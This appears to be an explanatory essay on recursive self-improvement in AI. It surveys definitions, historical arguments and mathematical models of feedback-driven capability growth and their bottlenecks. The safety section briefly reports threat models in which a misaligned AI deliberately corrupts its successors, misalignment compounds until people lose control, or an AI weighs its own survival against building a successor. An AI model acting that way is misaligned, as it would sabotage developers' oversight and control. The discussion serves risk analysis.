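# Recursive self-improvement in AI: how a system's capability combines with feedback from its own outputs

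## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system's output improves the system or its successor, which then does the next round of improving. The standard example is an AI that helps write the code for a better AI. RSI differs from ordinary progress in the second round, because a new system that is also better at AI research may find improvements the old one would have missed. How far this goes depends on the system's base capability (what it can do before any of its own output is fed back to it) and on the strength of the feedback loop (the route by which that output becomes an input to later performance or development).

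For decades, recursive self-improvement was a subject for thought experiments, because no AI system could do much useful AI research. Now companies use their models to build the next ones. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hands a growing share of its development work to Claude, though people there still choose most of the goals.

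### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

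Taken literally, the premises yield one better machine. An explosion requires that machine to design a third, the third a fourth, and so on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this repetition is implicit in Good's passage, and Good came close to stating it in his paper's summary, where he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. Even with repetition, the argument doesn't establish how large the second improvement is compared with the first. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong because, if each new machine finds a smaller improvement than the one before, the chain can go on forever and still produce very little total improvement.

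### Getting better at improving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI who did the most to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement", used the name "seed AI" in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for an AI that people design to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. To explain what would be new about it, he drew a distinction that Good's argument needs, dividing any process of improvement into an improver, which makes the changes, and a content base, which the improver works on.

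Yudkowsky calls a process weakly self-improving when there is positive feedback within its content but the improver's intelligence stays constant. His main example is human culture. Knowledge has grown at an accelerating pace because learning one thing makes it easier to learn the next, while the brains doing the learning have stayed more or less the same. In a strongly self-improving process, gains in the content also make the improver more intelligent. A system can therefore get much better at tasks without getting any better at improving itself.

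An optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into a faster-running form, can improve itself without improving its ability to improve. Running one on its own source code produces a faster compiler. Running that faster compiler on the same source code produces the same program again, because the first round changed the compiler's speed but not the optimizations it can apply. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursion, Magic* also considers a compiler that normally runs out of time before trying every optimization, so a faster version can optimize more. If the first round makes it 20% faster, the second brings the total to 24%, the third to 24.8%, and the total approaches 25%. This compiler does improve its ability to improve, but not by enough to sustain its gains, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the previous one.

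Yudkowsky's other case is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It worked with rules of thumb, including rules for proposing new rules, and it could rewrite those too. It became champion of a space-war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Its progress then stalled, even with Lenat pruning its rules. EURISKO had nearly complete access to its own workings, but its base capability was low and the access helped it little. The 2002 paper similarly warns that a young seed AI would be a weak programmer, so humans would do nearly all the improving at first, and that nobody should hope to bootstrap from an unintelligent core.

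According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected by 2008 that a capable process applied to itself would either flatline or explode, and that progress at anything like a human scale was very unlikely. AI now contributes to AI research, and neither extreme has occurred. This doesn't clearly refute his view, since people still do part of the work and the process has never been fully applied to itself, but it makes outcomes between the two extremes worth studying.

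### Where the output goes

Today's loops use large language models, and describing them requires a few terms from machine learning. A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama, an open model, has versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, most of which are weights, according to the explainer *Understanding AI*. *Training* repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model predicts its data better or scores higher on some task. *Inference* is running the trained model to get an answer, which doesn't change the weights. The *prompt* is the text that a user or a program gives the model, and the *context* is everything the model can read while it works, including the prompt and whatever it has written so far. The *scaffold* (some researchers say "harness") is the set of prompts, code, tools and memory around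 a model that turns it into a working agent.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complained that labels like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are applied to very different ambitions. They list revising outputs, adapting harnesses, training on self-generated data and doing AI research. Each activity corresponds to a different place where a system's output can feed back into the system.

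A model that writes software might draft a program, read the draft along with the error messages, and write a better draft. Its output has then returned to its context, and the benefit ends with the session unless something saves it. If the model also edits its own standing instructions or builds itself a tool for searching through code, that output returns to the scaffold and remains available for the next task. If its developers collect the programs that passed their tests and train the model on them, the output returns to the weights. The model might also write training code or run experiments for the company's next model, in which case its output returns through the development of a successor.

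The context and scaffold routes leave the model *frozen*, meaning that its weights do not change. A frozen model can improve only by making better use of abilities it already has or by using outside information, such as a test result. Training a model on its own output does change its weights. In the successor route, the model doing the research usually stays frozen while it works, and a different model with different weights takes over for the next round.

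Frozen systems are hard to classify in Yudkowsky's scheme. The weights resemble the human brain in his story about culture, because they stay constant while acting on a growing store of content. But the improver, which proposes and makes the changes, is the model together with its scaffold, and the scaffold can get better. Fixed weights alone therefore don't determine whether a system is weakly or strongly self-improving.

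### Rival definitions

Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the field's vocabulary from Good onwards and finds that most terms were coined once and never used again. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, but people mean different things by it. In a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two researchers sort the current uses. All involve feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any such feedback, while the researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

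Ord deliberately defines RSI broadly. His definition covers cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it, whether the AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also applies whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or quickly fizzle out. Favaro and Clark use RSI to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and they write that "we are not there yet". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* uses a definition between these two. It requires the AI to make itself meaningfully more capable and then use the improved version to make further improvements, but humans can stay involved.

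At a company where AI writes most of the code and people decide which experiments to run, RSI is already happening in Ord's sense but not in Favaro and Clark's. Determining whether it is happening in Lambert's sense requires measuring how fast the company's models are improving and whether that pace is increasing. So two people can agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about whether RSI has begun, and a law or company policy restricting "RSI" would start to apply at very different times depending on which definition it used.

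Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, respond by dropping the term from their technical work. They instead ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress in AI capabilities would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power, stopped growing. Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. A fully automated laboratory could slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers became better at finding them. A laboratory with a fixed human staff could accelerate, since the definition holds the number of people constant rather than removing them. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good, arguing that machines designing machines may not lead to an explosion if returns diminish or some part of the loop becomes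 a bottleneck.

Their question is useful because it identifies a quantity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when capability rises by one percent. This percentage is the feedback coupling, *r*. Growth accelerates by itself when *r* is above 1. Ord's broad definition suits this question because a process can count as RSI at any value of *r*, whereas Lambert's definition requires a high value.

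### Which "self" is improving?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, and the answer affects what counts as self-improvement. A frozen model that rewrites its scaffold has improved itself only if the "self" includes the scaffold as well as the model's weights. If the "self" is a whole company, it includes researchers, chips and data, and much of the improvement may come from parts that are not AI. A contributor to the forum discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* draws an older distinction between an AI that modifies itself and one that creates a successor, and thinks self-modification is much harder and may be impossible with neural networks.

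Salvaggio's other worry is about what guides the loop. Any process of this kind needs an evaluator, meaning a test, program, model or person that decides whether a proposed change is an improvement. Drawing on the survey by Chen and colleagues, he argues that every automated loop relies on some signal that stands in for human judgment. Good signals exist for tasks like coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but that doesn't mean they exist for everything else an AI would need in order to improve itself. He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too near its own speaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes noise.

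Microphone feedback is a useful comparison for recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't show that feedback is weak. A microphone howls because the loop is strong, and the loop amplifies whatever sound the equipment picks up best, which is rarely the sound people want. Similarly, an AI loop with a poor evaluator could quickly raise a system's scores without improving the abilities those scores are meant to measure.

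### Why the strength of the loop matters for safety

Ord gives four reasons to think RSI might be extremely dangerous. First, it would probably speed up the development of AI capabilities more than the things that keep them safe, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. Second, each released model would be a larger jump from the last, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. Third, a single misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. Fourth, RSI would widen the gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. If progress ran four times as fast, a three-month lead would be equivalent to a one-year lead at the earlier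 pace.

Most of these dangers come from speed, so they grow with the strength of the feedback. The exception is that an AI could corrupt its successor if it did enough of the work on the next model with little enough checking, even in a loop too weak to accelerate anything. The corruption need not be deliberate. Favaro and Clark raise the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

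Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the scenario is less likely than it sounds and that his case should lower estimates of existential risk from AI. He still favours careful regulation, since AI that never improves itself could hack, deceive people or help someone carry out a biological attack. The forum contributor suggests that an AI might hold back because building a more capable successor would give it an alignment problem of its own, and the successor might dispose of it along with the humans. This could matter a good deal for a future AI acting on its own initiative, but it matters less for current loops, in which people assign the work and the model does it.

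## How base capability and feedback combine in equations of growth

A linear amplifier is about the simplest system in which a base combines with feedback. It sends a fixed fraction of its output back to its input. If the base signal is *B* and the returned fraction is *g*, the first pass produces *B*, the second adds gB, the third adds g²B, and so on:

total = B + gB + g²B + … = B/(1 − g)

Feedback doubles *B* when *g* = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *g* = 0.9. Yudkowsky's compiler, whose first gain of 20% eventually grew to 25%, is an amplifier of this kind with *g* = 0.2. When *g* is 1 or above, each pass adds at least as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. As *g* approaches 1 from below, the total becomes very sensitive to small changes in *g*. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the multiple from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the multiple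 from 10 to 20.

An amplifier stays the same however loud the signal gets, but AI research changes the AI doing the research, so the strength of the feedback can change from one round to the next. A more capable AI finds improvements faster, but it may also face harder problems, because earlier rounds used up the easy ones. The amplifier formula also leaves out time, so the total is the same whether the passes take a second or a century. And doubling *B* always doubles the total, whereas a head start in research could have a much smaller or larger effect.

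### The power law

Most models of recursive self-improvement use a differential equation, which gives the rate at which a quantity is changing at each moment:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is some measure of capability, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, and *k* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *r* is the feedback coupling. Doubling *A* multiplies the rate of improvement by 1.4 when *r* is 0.5, by 2 when *r* is 1, and by 2.8 when *r* is 1.5.

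Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1), which shows why *r* = 1 is the threshold. If *r* is below 1, this rate falls as *A* rises. The system still improves by increasing amounts if *r* is positive, but those amounts shrink as a share of *A*. If *r* is 1, the rate is constant, as with compound interest, and growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, the rate rises with *A*, so growth is faster than exponential.

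If capability starts at A₀, the solution is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r)) when r is not 1

A(t) = A₀e^(kt) when r is 1

Setting both A₀ and *k* to 1 gives these values:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

At time 0.5 the fastest curve is only 14% above the slowest, so inferring *r* from early growth would require very good data.

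The effect of base capability also depends on *r*, and it is larger when feedback is stronger. Suppose a second system starts at 2 instead of 1. With *r* = 0.5, its proportional lead shrinks, and by time 10 it has reached 41 while the first system has reached 36. With *r* = 1, it stays twice as capable. With *r* = 1.5, its lead widens. At time 1 the second system is at 23 and the first is at 4, and the second reaches infinity at time 1.41 instead of 2.

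The constant *k* changes the timing of these curves but not their shape, yet it still matters. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Many of the dangers would follow even with *r* unchanged.

### What a singularity claims

The curve for *r* = 1.5 has a singularity at time 2, so *A* passes every finite level before then. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The usual claim is that the curve fits reality over some substantial range, and does so better than an equally simple alternative such as an exponential. That range can be very short in time even if it covers a large increase in capability. In the example, *A* takes 1.5 units of time to reach 16 and only another 0.49 to reach 40,000.

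Eventually something would stop the growth. Ord mentions the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of even optimally designed neural networks, and training data that lacks information about many subjects. From a singularity in the model, a forecaster can infer that some such limit must take over before a certain date, but not which limit or how high it is.

For some measures, reaching infinity wouldn't be strange. Suppose *A* is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes on that kind of task, *A* becomes infinite, while the percentage of correct answers reaches 100. Ord uses this example to show that a singularity can come from the choice of measure.

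*Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. The power law describes only the growth, so someone who accepts an *r* of 1.5 for programming ability still needs separate arguments about what better programming would do to the world.

### Faster than exponential, with no singularity

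In the power law, growth that outruns every exponential always reaches infinity in finite time. This is a peculiarity of that equation. More generally, let f(A) be the rate of improvement at capability *A*. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times over all levels from A₀ upwards gives the time needed to reach infinity:

T = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive throughout. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition. For the power law, the total is finite exactly when *r* is above 1.

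If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A never becomes infinite, because the time needed to reach a given level grows as log(log A), which also has no limit. Starting from 2, A is 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and about 1.1 million at time 3.

Ord suggests how this could arise. If each of *A* AI researchers becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to log *A*, the total rate of progress is proportional to *A* log *A*. Duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas would readily undo this effect, so this kind of growth is rare in equations like these, but it becomes normal if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

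*r* also may not stay constant. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post, gives the extreme example of noughts and crosses, where a player who has solved the game gains nothing from more intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration for a time but later becomes too weak. Suppose *r* is 1.5 until *A* reaches 100 and then falls to 0.5. *A* never reaches a singularity, but it still grows a hundredfold in the first 1.8 units of time.

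This limits what anyone could learn by measuring *r* at a real company. The blow-up condition depends on every level of capability up to infinity, so an *r* above 1 over the observable range is only weak evidence for a singularity. It is much better evidence that growth is accelerating now, which is more urgent to know.

### Where the exponent comes from

To explain why *r* might have a particular value, Ord and Cunningham and colleagues both start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

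dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, *A* usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

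The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them run the same experiments or spend their time coordinating, so λ is normally lower. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by 41%, and doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. Thousands of copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do because they would tend to have the same ideas, but they might duplicate less if they shared results better than people do.

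The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would keep improving efficiency by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts that percentage by about a quarter.

If the number of researchers doesn't change, L^λ is constant and *r* is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the steady exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the number of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put *r* well below 1, and that historical estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when no other feedback is included.

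AI adds another loop because efficiency gains create more researchers. If a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers and someone halves the computing power each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000. AI labour is therefore the amount of computing power *C* multiplied by efficiency, L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays fixed, this is the power law with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates by itself only if λ is greater than β, so the extra labour from each efficiency gain must more than offset the greater difficulty of the next one. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then *r* = 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the additional AI researchers multiply the percentage growth rate by 1.52 and the harder ideas divide it by 1.32, which makes growth 15% faster. If the two values are swapped, *r* = 0.8 and each doubling makes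 growth 13% slower.

These numbers are only illustrative, because λ and β are hard to estimate. The derivation also assumes AI can do every part of the research as well as people can. If some part still needs a person, or an experiment that takes a fixed amount of computing power, doubling the number of AI researchers adds less than λ implies.

The *r* used in this literature can be confused with the feedback coupling. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use *r* for λ/β, and Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, likewise call their *r* the returns to software R&D. This ratio is the return to research, meaning the percentage growth in efficiency from one percent growth in research effort. It passes 1 at the same point as the feedback coupling, but elsewhere the two can differ widely.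 With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the return to research is 3 and the feedback coupling is 1.2, so using 3 as the exponent in the power law would greatly overestimate growth.

A larger difference from Good's argument is that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but not more intelligent. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter whenever that was more productive. The bound applies to progress in AI research. Even unlimited computing power might not make today's kind of AI good at tasks whose output nobody can score cleanly, so an efficiency explosion could still leave AI below human level at some things.

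### Chalmers and proportional returns

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the premise on which Good's argument most depends as a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent again, and so on. The 49th machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who built the first.

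If the generations take equal time, this is exponential growth, or *r* = 1. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence therefore doesn't need growth to accelerate. It doesn't strictly need *r* = 1 either, because in the earlier example *A* still passes 100 with *r* = 0.5, though at time 18 rather than at time 4.6 as with exponential growth.

Chalmers says the thesis might fail through diminishing returns, where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains compound to only 21%, however many generations follow. This assumption is much harsher than it looks, since a power law would reproduce it only if *r* were about −6 between the first and second gains and −13 between the second and third. People who predict "diminishing returns" may mean either that growth slows down or that it stops, and evidence that *r* is below 1 supports only the slowdown.

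Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of exponentially shrinking gains must reach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which rules out such a series. That is a fair answer to the formal objection, but his argument still relies on the proportionality thesis as the reason to think each machine could build a successor that much better.

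Chalmers's positive case for the thesis is thin. He argues that small differences in design ability can have large effects, since Alan Turing helped produce the computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This suggests that progress depends strongly on the researcher's ability. But the thesis also requires that problems not get harder too quickly, and the comparison has no bearing on that because it involves two people facing the same problems.

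Chalmers also concedes that the argument depends on how one measures intelligence. If intelligence grows exponentially on one scale, its logarithm grows linearly, so the same machines have *r* = 1 on one scale and *r* = 0 on the other. Ord notes that a singularity survives this change of scale, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. Chalmers avoids the problem by replacing general intelligence with any ability that improves the capacity to build systems with more of that ability, such as programming. This leaves open how far other abilities would improve along with it.

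### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, frames the issue as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to become a better thinker. He introduces the idea with the first human-made nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, but says he isn't arguing by analogy.

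A reactor's behavior depends mainly on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further, the neutron level rose and then steadied, like the output of an amplifier with *g* below 1. One more pull raised the factor to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the reactor had reached the same factor without relying on these delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

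Yudkowsky describes three scenarios for AI: a "fizzle" when the multiplication factor is below 1, a "combustion" when it is slightly above 1, and an "explosion" when it is well above 1 and the returns come quickly. This factor and *r* measure different things, although both have a threshold at 1. The number of neutrons in a reactor grows exponentially whether the factor stays at 1.0006 or at 2, so *r* equals 1 in both cases. Growth would be faster than exponential only if the factor rose as the neutrons multiplied, or if the rounds got shorter.

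The argument that recursive self-improvement will fizzle out is that most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. On that assumption, 1,000 units of work produce about 6.908 units of performance (the natural logarithm of 1,000). Feeding those units back in, on top of the original work, raises performance only to 6.915, and further rounds leave it there.

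Yudkowsky answers with examples in which better methods changed the returns. A fixed chess program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, rises only linearly as computing power grows exponentially. Yet Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while running on roughly a fifth of the computing power, so logarithmic returns to hardware don't imply logarithmic returns to research. He also points to human evolution, where the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This example has no feedback in it, because producing more intelligent apes didn't make natural selection any better at designing them. It does suggest that β, the rate at which improvements get harder, might be modest if engineering a mind is anything like evolving one.

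### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) instead sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. Optimization power is the effort going into improvement, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists it. The guide calls this equation true by definition, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, complains that Bostrom supplies no units for its terms. Until someone supplies them, the equation can't be wrong or predict anything.

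In Bostrom's equation, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If optimization power grows as intelligence to the power *p*, and recalcitrance as intelligence to the power *q*, the rate is proportional to intelligence to the power *r*, where *r* = *p* − *q*. Benthall shows that growth is exponential (*r* = 1) when optimization power rises linearly with intelligence and recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance also rises linearly, growth eventually becomes linear (*r* = 0). To get *r* above 1, Bostrom needs recalcitrance to fall as the AI gets smarter, or optimization power to rise more than proportionately.

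The guide reports that Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall because a human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet, its owners could buy it far more hardware, or a single missing insight could be found. A commenter replies that developers would probably have used most of these opportunities before AI reached human level. Even if they hadn't, the unused hardware and reading material would raise *A* once, with no lasting effect on *r*.

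He also emphasizes a "crossover", the point beyond which the system itself contributes most of the effort to improve it. In Benthall's exponential case, the team's effort is constant and the AI's effort is proportional to its intelligence. At the crossover the two are equal, so a 1% gain in intelligence raises total effort by 0.5%, and *r* is 0.5. After that, *r* rises towards 1 without passing it. An AI could therefore do nearly all of its own development while its percentage growth rate was still slowly falling.

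Benthall argues against an explosion on the grounds that recalcitrance must become infinite. A system can't improve on perfectly accurate calculation, run faster than its hardware allows, or gather better data by rewriting itself. These limits are real, but they are consistent with any value of *r* today, because a system can accelerate for a long time before it gets near them.

### Hanson's objections

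The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt, most fully in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson asked why other tools that help to make better tools haven't improved explosively, a question repeated in the guide *Superintelligence 6*. Douglas Engelbart, for example, planned to use computers to build a rapidly self-improving set of tools. The guide gives a calculation that helps explain why. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Most tools speed up their own improvement only slightly because they do a tiny share of the work involved. Whether AI is different depends on how much of AI research it can do.

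Hanson also prefers to extrapolate from history. In a post that Yudkowsky quotes, he describes a series of periods of steady exponential growth that began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each faster than the last. The next period would have a doubling time of a week to a month. In the power law, this is a sudden jump in *k* while *r* stays close to 1.

Yudkowsky replies that curves produced by unchanging human brains can't be trusted once the researchers themselves improve. In his example, if the speed of computer chips grows exponentially with human designers, *r* is 1. If the designers run on the chips they are improving, doubling chip speed doubles the speed of their thinking, and *r* becomes 2. The reasoning is good, but the starting value of 1 is too high because, as Yudkowsky notes, Intel had to invest exponentially more researcher-hours to keep its chips improving.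 For a fixed staff, *r* was therefore below 1. Faster thinking adds 1 to that lower value, if nothing else slows the designers.

Hanson has another reason to distrust concepts like recalcitrance. People can invent any number of them, so he thinks they should prove useful on familiar problems before anyone applies them to remote ones. Jones's model meets this demand better than the verbal arguments do, because economists have estimated its exponents for ordinary industries. Applying those exponents to thousands of copies of an AI is still the kind of extrapolation Hanson warns about.

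Hanson argued against Chalmers that vastly greater intelligence doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since existing trends in IQ scores and culture would eventually produce it anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored timing. At three IQ points per decade, scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, far short of the increase Chalmers had in mind, which was as large as the gap between a mouse and a person.

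Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the models should include. In Hanson's models, human minds were copied as software, so buying more computers added workers. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important possibilities, which were faster, larger or better-designed minds, and made the forecasts predictably too low. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky's objection can also be made to the substitution L = CA, which adds workers without making any of them smarter.

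## Loops made of several links, and what can bottleneck them

Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they usually also let it train smarter ones. Cunningham and colleagues account for this second effect by treating capability as a separate quantity between algorithmic efficiency and research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model with the same training compute, and a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. This loop has two links and can fail at either one.

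### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw their model as a graph whose nodes are quantities, such as algorithmic efficiency *A*, capability *Q* and the rate of improvement dA/dt. An arrow runs from one node to another when the first is an input to the second. The arrow's elasticity is the percentage by which the second quantity changes when the first changes by one percent and everything else stays fixed.

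In the simplest version with AI in it, efficiency affects its own rate of improvement by two routes. The direct route reflects ideas getting harder to find, and its elasticity is 1 − β in Jones's model. The other goes through capability. Efficiency affects capability with elasticity *c*, and capability affects the rate of improvement with elasticity *h*.

Suppose *c* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.6. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises capability by 0.5%, which raises the rate of improvement by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3%. Elasticities along a loop therefore multiply. The direct route acts on the same rate at the same time, so its effect adds to this one. If β is 0.4, the direct route contributes 0.6% and the total is 0.9%. That total is the feedback coupling, and growth accelerates by itself if

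r = (1 − β) + hc > 1

To connect this to data, Cunningham and colleagues bundle human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort. This splits *h* into two links. Capability raises research effort with elasticity *m*, and effort raises the rate of improvement with elasticity λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work. Replacing *h* with λm, subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

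(λ/β) × m × c > 1

The first factor is the return to research. The second is how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and the third is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. Their product is the loop gain, the combined strength of all the links, scaled so that the threshold is 1. With λ = 0.6, *m* = 1 and the other values as before, the loop gain is 1.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.75. (The division requires β to be positive. If it weren't, ideas would be getting easier to find and efficiency could accelerate without AI.)

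Loop gain and *r* cross 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere, because r = 1 + β(loop gain − 1). In the example, *r* is 0.9. The earlier model, with AI labour equal to computing power times efficiency, is the special case where *m* × *c* is 1.

Writing the condition this way also avoids part of the problem of measuring intelligence. Squaring the capability scale doubles *c* and halves *m*, so the loop gain stays the same. Anyone estimating the two factors separately has to use the same scale for both, which is difficult when one estimate comes from benchmarks and the other from surveys of engineers.

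In a note on the paper, METR (2026) identifies the effect of capability on algorithmic progress as its most uncertain relationship. That effect is hard to predict from theory because nobody understands well how much extra intelligence helps with research or how AI researchers differ from human ones. Cunningham and colleagues hope to measure the elasticity directly instead, and their first rough calibration puts the loop gain below 1 but rising.

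### Human judgment

Any of these elasticities can change. A link weakens when its output comes to depend on something that isn't growing. How much it weakens depends on whether the inputs are complements (each is of little use without more of the other) or substitutes (plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other).

People are the most obvious scarce input. AI agents might write all the code and still lack the taste to choose which experiments to run. In Jones's model this can't be a bottleneck, because enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

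Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If AI could do half the tasks and its labour were unlimited, people would move to the other half. Total research capacity would then rise about sixfold and stop, given Tadepalli's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times the original capacity.

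A high ceiling helps only if there is enough AI labour to reach it. If the number of chips is fixed, automating more tasks leaves less AI labour for each one. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the rate.

Tadepalli uses historical trends to estimate the returns to capability and efficiency, scaled so that growth accelerates only if both exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the ranges are wide enough that either could fall below 1. Growth accelerated in 49% of simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them. This suggests that human judgment is a less likely obstacle than a shortage of AI labour. But the capability estimate is based on the length of software and research tasks that models can complete, and choosing a research direction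 is hard to turn into a timed task. The 49% figure also leaves out any limits from experiments or training runs.

### Experiments

AI companies test ideas by training experimental models, which takes a lot of computing power, or *compute*. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million new AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

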